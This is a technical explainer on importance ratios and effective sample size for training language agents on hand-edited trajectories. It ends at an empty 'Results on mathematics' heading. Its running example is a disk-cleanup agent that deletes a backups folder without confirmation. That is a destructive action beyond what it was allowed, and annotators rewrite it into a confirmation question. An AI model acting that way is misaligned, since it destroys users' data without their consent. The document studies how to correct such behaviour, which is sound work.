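# Importance ratios and effective sample size for hand-edited language-agent trajectories

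## Edited trajectories, importance ratios and effective sample size

A language agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools. It writes some reasoning, issues a command or a search, reads the result and continues. Developers record these runs and train later versions of the model on them. When a run contains an unsafe step, a person or another model can rewrite that step before training, so that the record shows what the agent should have done. Training on text that a model did not produce itself usually calls for importance sampling, a statistical correction that compares the text's probability under the model being trained with its probability under whatever produced it. The second probability is unknown for words that an editor typed.

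### What an editor changes

A *trajectory* is the full record of one run, made up of the instructions, the model's reasoning and tool calls, and what the tools returned. Potato, a tool for annotating data by hand, divides a run into thoughts, actions (the tool calls) and observations (the results). For example, an agent told to free up disk space might reason that old backups are expendable and delete a folder. An annotator could replace the delete command with one that lists the folder, insert a question to the user before the deletion, or rewrite the reasoning to note that nobody has confirmed the backups are redundant. *Edited tokens* are the tokens (the word pieces that a language model reads and writes) that the annotator puts in place of the agent's own.

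Potato's documentation page *Trajectory Correction → SFT/DPO Training Data* describes an editor that shows the annotator each step twice, as locked original text and as an editable copy. By default only the action can be edited, but a project can also allow edits to the thoughts and the final answer. The export then writes three files. The first holds both versions of every trace and the size of each edit. The second pairs each task with its corrected trace for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The third marks the corrected trace as "chosen" and the original as "rejected" for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains on such pairs. Both training files leave out unedited traces. None of the three files has a field for the agent's or the annotator's probabilities. Labelbox also offers trajectory editing on its own platform.

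*Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025) describes a hand-edited dataset of about 5,000 multi-turn tool-use trajectories. Its pipeline starts from a clean trajectory and breaks one tool call. A language model is given both versions and writes a short reflection on the error and a repaired call. Two annotators spent 18 days editing the reflections. The repaired call is a copy of the original correct one, and everything after it is copied unchanged from the clean trajectory. Each training record therefore combines a person's words, a model's words and a copied ending, so it is hard even to specify the distribution that produced it.

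### From an expectation to a ratio

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the tokens before it. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called a *policy*. The *current policy*, π, is the model in training, and the *behavior policy*, β, is the distribution that produced the tokens in the training data. Data are *on-policy* if the current policy sampled them and *off-policy* otherwise. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also sorts training methods by where the trajectories come from, and classes demonstrations, outputs of a teacher model and replayed traces from earlier policies as off-policy. An edited trajectory is off-policy at the edit even when the current policy sampled every other token in it.

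Suppose a developer wants the average of some quantity *f* (a reward, say, or a gradient) over what the current policy would do, but has samples only from β. The standard fix, which Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy*, write out for language models, is to multiply and divide by β:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi}[f(z)]=\sum_z \pi(z)f(z)=\sum_z \beta(z)\,\frac{\pi(z)}{\beta(z)}\,f(z)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\beta}\!\left[\frac{\pi(z)}{\beta(z)}\,f(z)\right]$$

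The fraction π(z)/β(z) is the *importance ratio*, ρ. Suppose an earlier version of the disk agent asked before deleting in 20% of runs and the current version asks in 50%. In the old logs, a run where the agent asked gets the weight 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and a run where it didn't gets 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. Out of 100 old runs, the 20 where it asked have a total weight of 50, and so do the other 80, so the weighted logs match the current version's 50% rate. The average weight is 1. This holds in general because summing β·π/β over all outcomes gives the sum of π, which is 1.

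For a single token the ratio is π's probability for that token, given everything before it, divided by β's. For a whole trajectory the probabilities multiply, and the environment comes in. Write *h* for the history before a turn, *a* for what the agent writes, *o* for what the tool returns, and *P* for the chance that the environment returns it:

$$\frac{\prod_t \pi(a_t\mid h_t)\,P(o_t\mid h_t,a_t)}{\prod_t \beta(a_t\mid h_t)\,P(o_t\mid h_t,a_t)}=\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_t\mid h_t)}{\beta(a_t\mid h_t)}$$

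The probability that a search engine returns a particular page of results is unknown, but it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the importance ratio, so it cancels. This works only if the environment produced each output in response to the command shown. If an annotator changes a command and keeps the old output, or types in a plausible one, the *P* in the numerator has no matching factor in the denominator. It may well be zero, for instance when the trace lists files that the folder never held. Running the edited command and letting the agent continue from the real result avoids this problem.

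A related problem arises when the annotator keeps the turns that follow an edit. The agent wrote those turns before the edit, so any probabilities recorded for them are conditioned on the original text.

The product of the per-token ratios over a long trajectory is an exact correction, but its variance makes it nearly unusable. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, show that if the per-token ratios are independent and the ratio at token *t* has variance $\chi^2_t$, the product has variance $\prod_t(1+\chi^2_t)-1$. A per-token variance of 0.01 gives a variance of about 21,000 over a thousand tokens. Common training methods therefore use only each token's own ratio and ignore the earlier ones. This keeps the variance low but biases the result, because it leaves out how likely the current policy was to reach that point. Zhang and colleagues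 propose multiplying the ratios up to and including the current token. They leave out later ratios because these average to one and would only add noise.

*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) formalizes the worry about single-token ratios. It constructs cases in which the ratios of the retained tokens are not tiny, but the current policy almost never writes the prefix that leads to them. Edits can easily produce such cases. Once the question about the backups is in the context, the tokens that follow may be likely under the current policy, with ratios near one, even if that policy would hardly ever have asked the question.

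### Why an edited token has no behavior probability

When an agent runs, the software that samples its tokens can save the probability of each one as it goes. Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, store these numbers with every trajectory that they keep for reuse, and Fakoor and colleagues take all their denominators from such a record. A human editor leaves no such record. The annotator reads the trace, writes one correction and moves on. There may be some fact about how often this person, shown the same trace afresh, would type the same thirty tokens, but nobody has measured it. More annotators hardly help. Potato exports a separate record for each person who edited a trace, yet five people will probably write five different sentences, and each sentence then has an observed frequency of one in five whatever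 its real probability was. (An editor that is itself a language model does have token probabilities, provided that someone saved them.)

*MOER* (2026) trains a model on a mixture of its own attempts and an expert's. It describes the expert's policy as "typically inaccessible" and, as is standard practice, sets that policy's probability to 1. A *substitute probability* is any number used in place of the missing denominator in the importance ratio.

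An unknown probability is a different problem from a probability of zero. The annotator's correction had some positive probability that we don't know, and a bad guess at it puts the wrong weight on a sample that exists. The annotator would never write the unconfirmed deletion, so its probability was zero and there is no sample to weight. Importance sampling requires the proposal (here β) to give some probability to everything the target (here π) can produce, a condition that *Importance Sampling* (Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues, 2015) builds into its definition. An annotator whose job is to remove unsafe deletions breaks this condition on purpose. If the current agent still deletes without asking in half its runs, the corrected data contain nothing about those runs, and no choice of denominator can supply the missing information.

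A simpler form of this problem arose in machine translation some years earlier. Commercial translation systems log only their most probable output, so the logging probability is 1 for every logged sentence and 0 for every alternative. Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, used 1 as the denominator of the importance ratio and called the resulting sampling bias unavoidable. The basic objective, reward times current probability, also has a flaw. Because rewards are never negative, it increases whenever any logged translation with a positive reward becomes more probable, even a poor one.

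Lawrence and colleagues repaired this by normalising the probabilities of the logged translations to a fixed total, so that raising one lowers others, and by adding a learned estimate of the reward. In simulations this gained up to 2 points of BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with reference translations. They conjecture that varied inputs provided the exploration that the logged outputs lacked. A model can therefore still learn something from a log without alternatives. But their models were linear, and a follow-up, *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation* (2017), left the extension to neural networks open, partly because normalising over the whole log takes too much memory. They also used a logging probability of 1, which was correct for their system but would not be for a human editor.

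### Effective sample size

If the ratios vary a lot, a few samples carry most of the weight and the rest contribute little. The *effective sample size* (ESS) puts a number on this:

$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If one of four runs from the old disk agent asked before deleting, that run has a weight of 2.5 and the others have weights of 0.625 each. The square of their sum is 19.1 and the sum of their squares is 7.4, so the ESS is 19.1/7.4, or about 2.6. The four runs are worth roughly 2.6 runs of the current agent. Agapiou and colleagues note that *k* equal weights, with all the others at zero, give an ESS of exactly *k*, so four equal weights would give 4 and a single non-zero weight would give 1.

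To see what the number measures, divide by the number of samples N. ESS/N is then the squared mean of the weights over the mean of their squares. With many samples the mean tends to 1, and the mean square tends to the average of ρ² under β, which is 1 plus the variance of ρ. That variance has a name of its own, the chi-squared divergence of π from β, so

$$\frac{\mathrm{ESS}}{N}\;\to\;\frac{1}{1+\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\beta)}$$

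*Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) gives the same derivation in a few lines. For the disk agent, the average of ρ² is 0.8 × 0.625² + 0.2 × 2.5² = 1.5625, so the effective sample size of a large set of old logs is 1/1.5625 = 64% of the number of logs.

Work on language models more often reports the *KL divergence*, the average log-ratio of two distributions over samples from the first:

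$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi}\!\left[\ln\frac{\pi(z)}{\beta(z)}\right]$$

Swapping the two policies changes the KL divergence. The difference is small for the disk agent, where KL(π‖β) is 0.223 and KL(β‖π) is 0.193, but it can be infinite with an editor. KL(π‖β) averages over what the agent would write, so it becomes infinite if the agent might write something that the editor never would. KL(β‖π) averages over the editor's text and can stay modest as long as the agent assigns that text a reasonably high probability.

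KL(π‖β) puts a ceiling on the limit of ESS/N. The average of ρ² under β equals the average of ρ under π, and by Jensen's inequality the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithm. Hence ln(1 + χ²) ≥ KL(π‖β), and

$$\frac{1}{1+\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\beta)}\;\le\;e^{-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\beta)}$$

For the disk agent, this bound is 0.64 ≤ 0.80. *Context-aware surrogate modeling for balancing approximation and sampling costs* (2020) derives the bound from Jensen's inequality in this way, and Ma and colleagues derive it differently. They use it to argue that a stored trajectory loses value exponentially as the model drifts from the version that produced it, and they give older trajectories less weight. Weighting by age relies on the heuristic that KL grows in proportion to the number of training steps.

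The inequality means that a large KL(π‖β) guarantees a small ESS in the long run, but a small KL(π‖β) doesn't guarantee a large ESS. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) gives an example in which the KL divergence is finite and the error variance is infinite. In a milder case, the old agent asks in one run out of a thousand, while the current agent still asks in 50% of runs. The upper bound from KL on the long-run ESS is then 6.3% of the sample size, but the true value is 0.4%.

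It is not obvious whether the KL divergence or the variance of the weights is the better guide to how much data one needs. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that in a fairly general setting about exp(KL(π‖β)) samples are both necessary and sufficient for an accurate estimate. The variance is sensitive to rare, enormous weights that most batches never contain, so in some problems it overstates the difficulty.

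Those rare weights also make ESS unreliable as a practical warning. If we draw 100 runs from the agent that asks a question once in a thousand runs, about nine in ten such batches will contain no question. All the weights in those batches are equal, so the formula returns the maximum ESS of 100 even though the behaviour of interest never occurs in the logs.

Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, trace this to the formula's derivation. The original definition, from a 1992 technical report by Kong, compares the variances of two estimates of one particular quantity, one from N direct samples of the target and the other from the weighted samples. Usually neither variance can be computed, so the everyday formula replaces them through several approximations, which remove the quantity of interest. The same batch, with the same ESS, may therefore work well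 for estimating average task reward but be useless for estimating how often the agent asks first. The formula always returns a value between 1 and N, even when the true variance is infinite, and it returns N for N copies of one sample with equal weights. Its derivation also assumes that all the samples come from a single proposal distribution, which is not true of a batch of trajectories that are part agent and part editor.

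In the extreme case where the editor always inserts the question, edited data can have the maximum ESS even though KL(π‖β) is infinite. Even if we knew that the denominator was 1, each sample would get the weight 0.5/1, so the weights would all be equal and the ESS would be N. The KL is infinite because the current agent sometimes deletes without asking and the editor never does. The ceiling derived above does not apply, since it assumes that β covers everything π can produce.

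### Training on edits, and transfer

*Perplexity* is a common measure of distance that doesn't require the denominator, so anyone with access to the model can compute it for an edit. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token under the current policy. A text in which every token had probability 0.25 has perplexity 4, and a higher value means the text is less likely under the model. But perplexity mixes distance from the editor with the editor's own entropy, meaning how much the editor's wording would vary from one attempt to the next. Averaged over everything the editor might write, the negative log-probability is KL(β‖π) plus that entropy, and a single version of each edit is not enough to separate the two.

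*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) also does without the ratio. It treats the given text as correct and trains the model to raise that text's probability, token by token. Over many edits this lowers KL(β‖π), since the editor's entropy does not depend on the model. SFT does not need the missing denominator because it does not estimate an average over the current policy's own behaviour.

The reinforcement learning method *GRPO* (group relative policy optimization) does estimate an advantage. The model attempts the same task several times, and a scoring procedure rewards each attempt. An attempt's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt out of four earns 1 and the others earn 0, the advantages are 1.5 for the success and −0.5 for each failure. Each token's importance ratio is multiplied by the advantage of its attempt. A clipping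 rule stops a token's gradient once its ratio has moved past a set bound in the direction the advantage pushes it. The denominators of the ratios come from the snapshot of the model that made the attempts. The mixed form of GRPO that *MOER* builds on adds outside trajectories to the group. An edited trajectory can be added in the same way, and its reward then shifts the advantages of all the others, but it has no denominators for the edited tokens.

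A safety edit is meant to change what the agent does when nobody is editing. Zhao and colleagues separate whether a model reaches a useful state from whether it takes a useful action once there, and note that the two interact because each chosen token becomes part of the next state. An edit supplies both the state and the action. The disk agent learns to wait for an answer to a question that somebody else wrote into its history. Without the edit, it has to ask that question itself, after its own earlier reasoning, in which it may already have decided on deletion.

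*Transfer* means that the corrected behaviour appears when the agent acts on its own in states it reached itself. If the denominators are sound, a large variance in the ratios shows that the agent and the editor are far apart before training. But training is meant to make improbable text probable, so this initial distance may not predict whether the trained agent will ask about the backups on its own.

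## One edited tool call worked through with four denominators

The numbers in this example are made up. The disk agent is about to run `rm -r backups`, which deletes the backups folder, and an annotator replaces the call with a ten-token question asking the user to confirm. Similar corrections occur in practice. In *Rollout-Time Intervention*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) have a model repair an agent's steps during a run. For retail and airline tasks, they instruct the model to make the agent list the details and get an explicit "yes" before any change to the database.

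To keep the arithmetic to ten tokens, suppose that the run ends with the question and that the current policy sampled everything before it. The current policy gives the first token of the question a probability of 0.001, because at this point the agent nearly always issues a command. It gives the second token 0.05. The other eight get 0.8 each, since a confirmation question is fairly predictable once it is under way. The probability of the whole question is

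$$0.001\times 0.05\times 0.8^{8}\approx 8.4\times 10^{-6}$$

or 8.4 in a million. (Its perplexity is only about 3.2, because eight easy tokens dilute two hard ones.)

The batch also holds seven unedited runs, freshly sampled from the current policy, with a weight of 1 each. If the edited run has weight *w*, then

$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{(7+w)^2}{7+w^2}$$

and *w* is 8.4 in a million divided by whatever the developer puts in the denominator.

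### Recomputing the probability with the same checkpoint

The easiest substitute probability to get is the model's own. The developer runs the current checkpoint over the edited text and records each token's probability, which training software does anyway. The numerator and denominator are then equal, so every ratio is 1, *w* is 1, and the ESS is 8 out of 8.

The effective sample size would also be 8 if the annotator had pasted in unrelated text. The calculation compares the current policy with itself and leaves out the annotator's distribution, so a ratio of 1 means only that nobody updated the model between the two passes.

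Chen and colleagues do something close to this. They remove the instructions that guided the repair and rescore the corrected step under the prompt the agent normally sees. Their objective keeps GRPO's ordinary ratio, which implies that this score is the denominator. They acknowledge that the corrected step comes from a different distribution, and they use a perplexity filter to remove the corrections least like the agent's own output.

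Recomputed probabilities can be wrong even for tokens that the agent sampled. The software that generates text and the software that trains the model may assign different probabilities to the same token, and a developer who recomputes the denominators with the training software won't see the difference. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2026) therefore stores each token's probability when it is sampled. *InterQ-RL* (Hao, Liu et al., 2026) measured the difference for agents that generate text in 8-bit arithmetic to save memory. With identical weights on both sides, the estimated KL divergence had a median of 1.03 late in training. It fell to 0.029 when the training software imitated the 8-bit rounding, and was 0.0014 when the agent generated its text in 16-bit arithmetic.

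The recomputed weight gives a badly wrong estimate of the agent's behaviour. It counts the edited run as one ordinary sample out of eight, which implies that the current agent asks this question in 12.5% of runs. The true figure is 0.00084%, about 15,000 times lower. ESS can't reveal this kind of error. Elvira and colleagues point out that its derivation leaves out bias, so ESS can look good when the bias is large. They are discussing the bias from normalising the weights in a small sample, but the formula also leaves out bias from a wrong denominator.

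Keeping the original run in the batch with its edited copy adds a further bias, because the moment before the deletion then counts twice. *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (2023) illustrates the problem with two logged samples and a person's judgement about an action that the logged policy never took. Adding the judgement as a third sample biases the estimate, because the situation it concerns is then overrepresented. The paper proposes weights that preserve the original mix of situations.

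The recomputed denominator can still be a good choice for training, although an ESS of 8 is no evidence of that. When a token's ratio is 1, the gradient of the ratio equals the gradient of the token's log-probability, so the first update is SFT on the edit multiplied by the edited run's advantage. If only the edited run earns a reward, that advantage is about 2.5. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its logit, the raw score the model gives it before converting scores to probabilities, is 1 minus the token's probability. That is 0.999 for the first token of the question, 0.95 for the second and 0.2 for each of the rest. The update therefore pushes hardest on the token where the agent chooses between asking and deleting, which is where a safety correction should push.

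### A denominator of 1, and an editing model's own probabilities

If the developer sets the missing probability to 1, as *MOER* does, *w* is 8.4 in a million and the ESS is 7.00002. Weighted as a whole trajectory, the correction has about 1/120,000 of the influence of an ordinary run. Deleting the edited run from the batch would give almost the same ESS, yet few people would worry about an ESS of 7 out of 8, or 87.5%.

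Training methods that use each token's own ratio shrink the edit less drastically, but they distribute the update oddly. With a denominator of 1, each token's ratio is its current probability, so the push on the logits is 0.001 × 0.999 ≈ 0.001 for the first token, 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05 for the second and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for each of the last eight. Most of the update goes to wording that the agent would produce anyway once it had begun to ask. The decision to ask gets about 1/160 of the push that each closing token gets, a problem that LUFFY, the best-known method with this denominator, is designed to correct. If all eight runs were ten tokens long, the ESS over single tokens would be 77.8 out of 80.

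The ratio of 0.8 on the later tokens doesn't account for how rarely the current agent reaches them. The agent writes the first two tokens of the question in only one run out of 20,000.

Now suppose a language model makes the edit and its token probabilities are saved. It gave the first token 0.6, the second 0.7 and the others 0.9 each, which multiply to about 0.18. Dividing 8.4 in a million by 0.18 gives a weight of 46 in a million and an ESS of 7.0001. Because the probabilities were saved, the developer doesn't have to estimate the behavior policy from the data, which is what the textbook survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests when that policy is unknown. The result is still practically the same as with a denominator of 1, because the numerator is tiny and the better denominator only changes the weight by a factor of 5.5.

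Even saved token probabilities can be the wrong ones if the editing model decoded greedily, always picking its most probable token instead of sampling. It was then certain to produce this text, so the text's true probability was 1, not 0.18. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), which estimates an agent's performance from logs, has this problem with its baselines. Its logged agents decode greedily, so the token probabilities it recovers by rescoring the logs are only proxies for the agents' actual probabilities.

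The same paper describes a further difficulty that matters more for safety edits. Many different texts can lead to the same action, so the probability of an action is the sum over all the texts that produce it, and there are too many to list. The 8.4 in a million is the probability of this annotator's exact wording. If the agent asks the user in some form in 2% of runs, using other words, and the annotator always asks, the ratio for the act of asking is 0.02, about 2,400 times the ratio for the exact sentence. A very small ratio can therefore mean that the agent rarely behaves this way or only that it rarely uses this wording, and the token probabilities of one edit do not show which.

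When a batch contains a single edit, the ESS lies between 7 and 8 for any *w* between 0 and 1. It drops below 7 only when *w* exceeds 7/3, that is, when the current policy is more than twice as likely to write the edit as the denominator implies. An edit that the agent would never have written gets a low weight, so it contributes almost nothing to the batch while the ESS stays near 7. The ESS therefore does not detect the edits most foreign to the agent, even though a low ESS is usually taken as a sign that data are too foreign to use.

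A batch made up only of edits is different, since ESS depends on the weights relative to each other. Take this question and a wordier version with ten more tokens, each also with probability 0.8. With a denominator of 1, the longer version has about a tenth of the shorter one's weight, and the two together have an ESS of 1.2. The ESS is low because one annotator used more words to ask the same question.

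### The old checkpoint as denominator, after training

Suppose now that the developer saves the recomputed probabilities with the edited run, trains the model for a while and then comes back to the same run. Training has raised the first token of the question from 0.001 to 0.5 and left the other nine unchanged. The seven other runs in the batch are fresh, so they still have a weight of 1. With the old checkpoint in the denominator, the nine unchanged tokens have ratios of 1 and the first token has a ratio of 0.5/0.001, so *w* is 500 and

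$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{507^2}{7+500^2}\approx 1.03$$

The edited run now has 98.6% of the total weight. This can happen because, as Fakoor and colleagues note, a ratio can't go below zero but has no upper limit, so a few tokens that were unlikely under the behavior policy can dominate the gradient.

An ESS of 1.03 means that one run will determine nearly all of the next update, unless clipping removes that token's gradient. But the ESS is a misleading measure of whether the correction is working, because it fell from 8 to 1.03 as the agent went from almost never beginning this question to beginning it half the time. A developer who discarded edits with large ratios would discard this one just as the model was learning it.

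It is less clear how much the agent has learned. The second token still has a probability of 0.05, so the agent writes the full question only 0.42% of the time. After the new opening, it may ask in other words or announce that it is deleting the folder, and the ratio is 500 in both cases.

A ratio of 500 can occur without a noticeable change in behaviour. A token whose probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.005 has that ratio, yet the agent still hardly ever writes it. As Hu and colleagues emphasise, ratios measure relative change, so they exaggerate changes to rare tokens. Their alternative reduces each prediction to two outcomes, this token or any other, and takes the KL divergence between the stored and current probabilities. This gives 0.69 for the move from 0.001 to 0.5, and 0.005 for the move from 0.00001 to 0.005. They then average over the whole trajectory and drop it if the average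 exceeds a threshold, with a recommended default of 0.05. The ten tokens of the confirmation question average 0.069 on their own and would be dropped. With 190 unchanged tokens around them, the average falls to 0.003 and the trajectory is kept. Averaging suits their purpose of limiting how stale a whole trajectory may be, but it can hide a short edit in a long one.

Hao and colleagues split the ratio into two factors, which helps to sort out the four denominators. They use it for the 8-bit problem, but it also holds for an editor:

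$$\frac{\pi_{\text{now}}}{\beta}=\frac{\pi_{\text{now}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\times\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\beta}$$

The factor π_now/π_old measures how far training has moved the model, and π_old/β measures how far the agent initially was from the editor. In the example with the editing model, the first is 500 and the second is 0.000046, so their product is 0.023. Using the old checkpoint's probability as the denominator leaves out the second factor, and recomputing the denominator with the current model leaves out both.

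| Denominator for the edit | Weight before training | ESS before | Weight after training | ESS after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current checkpoint, recomputed each time | 1 | 8.00 | 1 | 8.00 |
| 1 | 0.0000084 | 7.00 | 0.0042 | 7.01 |
| Editing model's own probability | 0.000046 | 7.00 | 0.023 | 7.05 |
| Checkpoint from before training | 1 | 8.00 | 500 | 1.03 |

The edit, the model and the training are the same in every row. As the agent learns to begin the question, ESS stays the same, rises slightly or collapses, depending on the denominator the developer chose. With the editing model's probabilities in the denominator, the weight rises towards 1 as the agent learns to write like the editor, and ESS rises with it, whereas with the old checkpoint's probabilities, the same learning moves the weight away from 1. A large variance in the ratios is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the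 denominator.

Other versions of ESS do not help. *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) lists two common ones, the inverse of the largest normalised weight and a measure based on the entropy of the weights. Both use only the weights, as the standard formula does. With the old checkpoint they come to 1.01 and 1.10, and with a recomputed denominator both are 8.

### Changing the call and keeping its output

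So far the edited run has ended with a question. Suppose instead that the annotator replaces `rm -r backups` with `ls backups`, which lists the folder's contents, and leaves the rest of the record unchanged. `rm` normally prints nothing when it succeeds, so the record now shows an agent that listed the backups folder and got a blank result, as if the folder were empty. That result looks ordinary. If a later turn removes the "empty" folder, the edited run demonstrates deleting backups after a check that never happened.

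The environment's probabilities no longer cancel in the ratio for this turn. Write *a* for the original command, *a′* for the edited one and *o* for the blank output:

$$\frac{\pi(a'\mid h)}{\beta(a'\mid h)}\times\frac{P(o\mid h,a')}{P(o\mid h,a)}$$

A blank output has probability close to 1 after the deletion and 0 after `ls` on a folder full of backups. The right weight for the run is therefore 0, whatever the token probabilities are, because no agent could have produced this record on that disk. With a recomputed denominator, the software still gives the run a weight of 1 and the batch an ESS of 8.

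Tool outputs have no token ratios, so a developer inspecting the ratios could not tell from them that the blank result is false. Hao and colleagues note that tool outputs are also excluded from the loss but stay in the context for every later action. The blank result therefore still influences everything the model learns from the turns that follow.

Those turns may look normal too. If the developer recomputes the probabilities for those turns, the ratios are all 1. Probabilities saved during the original run will differ somewhat from the new ones because the context has changed, but they would also differ after an honest edit. SFT uses no ratios but has the same problem, because it trains the model to continue from a result the command did not produce.

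With a search engine, the correct factor is often not exactly zero. An annotator might narrow a query and keep the old results, some of which the new query would also have returned. Nobody can compute the probability of the old results under the new query, so the developer can't reweight the run and has to run the new query instead.

Two recent systems for editing agent data do this. *EvoIn* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has a model rewrite trajectories that an agent produced with extra instructions and tools, so that they read as if the agent had worked without that help. When the model changes a call's arguments, it marks the call to be executed again. It is instructed not to present the old output as the new call's result, and to revise every later passage that mentions the old result. The pipeline then replays the whole trajectory and rejects it if any action fails or is not replayed.

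Simpler checks appear to miss many faults, judging by their development log. The first version's outputs all passed checks on the format, the tool definitions and the final answer, but when the team read ten of them by hand, only one was fit for training. Common faults included leftover instructions and file reads that the system had cut short but that the text treated as complete. After the team added replay and evidence checks, the number of usable trajectories in later rounds was five, three, one and two. It reached eight only when they added a step that repaired the specific faults found and replayed the run again. Ten trajectories is a small sample, and the team tuned the pipeline on those same ten, but no importance ratio would have caught faults of this kind.

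Dou and colleagues' agent mostly reads documents, which are the same on every replay, but the contents of a disk can change. *FullStack-Agent* (2026) deals with coding agents, whose commands change the project as they run. It resets the project to a fixed starting state and goes through the calls in order. It re-runs calls that change files, and for calls that inspect files, it replaces the old output with newly computed output. The disk agent would need the same treatment, starting from a snapshot of the disk taken before the edit.

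Chen and colleagues avoid stale outputs by correcting the agent during the run. Once a correction passes their checks, the agent continues from it, so every later result responds to the recorded actions. This also works when the agent asks the user a question, because a language model plays the customer in their customer-service tasks. An annotator who edits an archived run can't continue the original run. The real user never saw the question about the backups, and a "yes" from a simulated user is drawn from the simulator's distribution. Its probability cancels in the importance ratio only if the agent will face the same simulator again.

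## Setting the missing probability to one: LUFFY

LUFFY trains a language model on its own attempts at a problem together with a solution from a stronger model. For every token of that solution, it sets the denominator of the importance ratio to 1. In *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) developed it for mathematics, where a program can check the final answer and give a reward of 1 or 0.

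### One outside solution in a group of eight

For each problem, the model makes seven attempts, and the eighth member of the GRPO group is a correct solution by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. Yan and colleagues leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so an advantage is the reward minus the group's mean reward. If all seven attempts fail, the mean is 1/8, and the outside solution gets an advantage of 0.875. If four attempts succeed, its advantage drops to 0.375, the same as that of each correct attempt. If all seven succeed, every advantage is 0 and the outside solution has no effect. The model therefore imitates the outside solution most on problems it can't yet solve. Likewise, if the scoring procedure rewards asking before deleting, an edited run of the disk agent would get its largest advantage while the agent never asks.

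The model's own tokens have the usual GRPO ratio. For the outside tokens, the paper's equations divide by π_φ, the probability that the outside model gave each token. Yan and colleagues state that their theory holds for any well-defined π_φ. Their implementation sets it to 1 because the two models may split text into different tokens and ready-made datasets come without probabilities. They also switch off clipping for the outside tokens. That probably changes little, because the clipping bound for a rewarded token is above 1, and the ratio, a probability divided by 1, never exceeds 1.

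The proof that training converges only weakly supports the method as Yan and colleagues ran it. The proof requires every weight to lie between two positive bounds, and its guarantee weakens with the square root of the upper bound divided by the lower one. Yan and colleagues say that setting π_φ to 1 preserves the guarantee, but the weight is then the token's own probability, and without clipping it can be arbitrarily close to zero. A single token with weight 0.001 loosens the guarantee by a factor of about 32 compared with equal weights. One step of the proof also replaces the average of weight times gradient with the weight times the average gradient. This is valid only if the weight and gradient are uncorrelated, which is hard to assume when the weight is the token's probability.

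### The gradient with a denominator of 1

For an outside token with probability π, the ratio is π/1, and its gradient is

$$\nabla \pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$$

The SFT gradient for the same token is ∇log π. With a denominator of 1, each token gets its SFT gradient multiplied by its probability and by the solution's advantage. Before multiplying by the advantage, a token with probability 0.8 gets 80% of its SFT gradient, and a token with probability 0.001 gets a thousandth.

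*Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (Lv, Zuo et al., 2025) presents SFT, GRPO and LUFFY as one gradient formula: the advantage times ∇π, divided by a reference probability. SFT divides by the current probability, which turns ∇π into ∇log π. GRPO divides by the probability under the model snapshot that generated the attempt, and LUFFY divides by 1. Lv, Zuo and colleagues note that dividing by 1 would be right if the outside data covered all possible behaviour evenly, but real datasets are far too small for that. They also note that the constant introduces a lot of bias.

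Because the push on a token is proportional to the token's probability, an unlikely token gains probability slowly, and its push stays small. Yan and colleagues saw a related problem when they trained with the plain ratio, as the entropy of the model's output fell much faster than in on-policy training. They attribute this to training reinforcing the outside tokens that were already likely under the model, but not the rest. The model's validation score rose quickly at first, then flattened and ended level with on-policy training.

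### Policy shaping

Their remedy is *policy shaping*, which passes the ratio through a function before using it:

$$f(x)=\frac{x}{x+\gamma},\qquad \gamma=0.1$$

With a denominator of 1, *x* is the token's probability. The gradient of f(π) is f′(π)·π·∇log π, so the multiplier on the SFT gradient changes from π to

$$\frac{\gamma\,\pi}{(\pi+\gamma)^2}$$

The table gives this multiplier for the three probabilities in the disk agent's confirmation question. The last column is a simplified estimate of how much training it would take to raise the first token's probability from 0.001 to 0.5. It assumes small steps of plain gradient ascent, a constant advantage and no influence from other tokens.

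| Training rule | Weight at 0.001 | Weight at 0.05 | Weight at 0.8 | Training needed to go from 0.001 to 0.5 (SFT = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Denominator of 1 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 128 |
| Denominator of 1 with shaping | 0.0098 | 0.22 | 0.099 | 16 |

Shaping raises the weight of tokens with probability below about 0.22 and lowers the weight of those above. The weight peaks at 0.25, for a token with probability 0.1. For very unlikely tokens, the weight is roughly ten times the probability. Shaping therefore never raises a weight more than tenfold, and a token with probability 0.00001 still gets only a ten-thousandth of the weight it would get in SFT.

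In the confirmation question, shaping raises the push on the first token's logit from about 1/160 of the push on each closing token to about half of it. The second token, which has probability 0.05, gains the most and now gets more than half of the total push. Policy shaping therefore helps a lot with tokens that the agent sometimes writes, but much less with tokens it almost never writes, which a safety edit may depend on.

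### Results on mathematics

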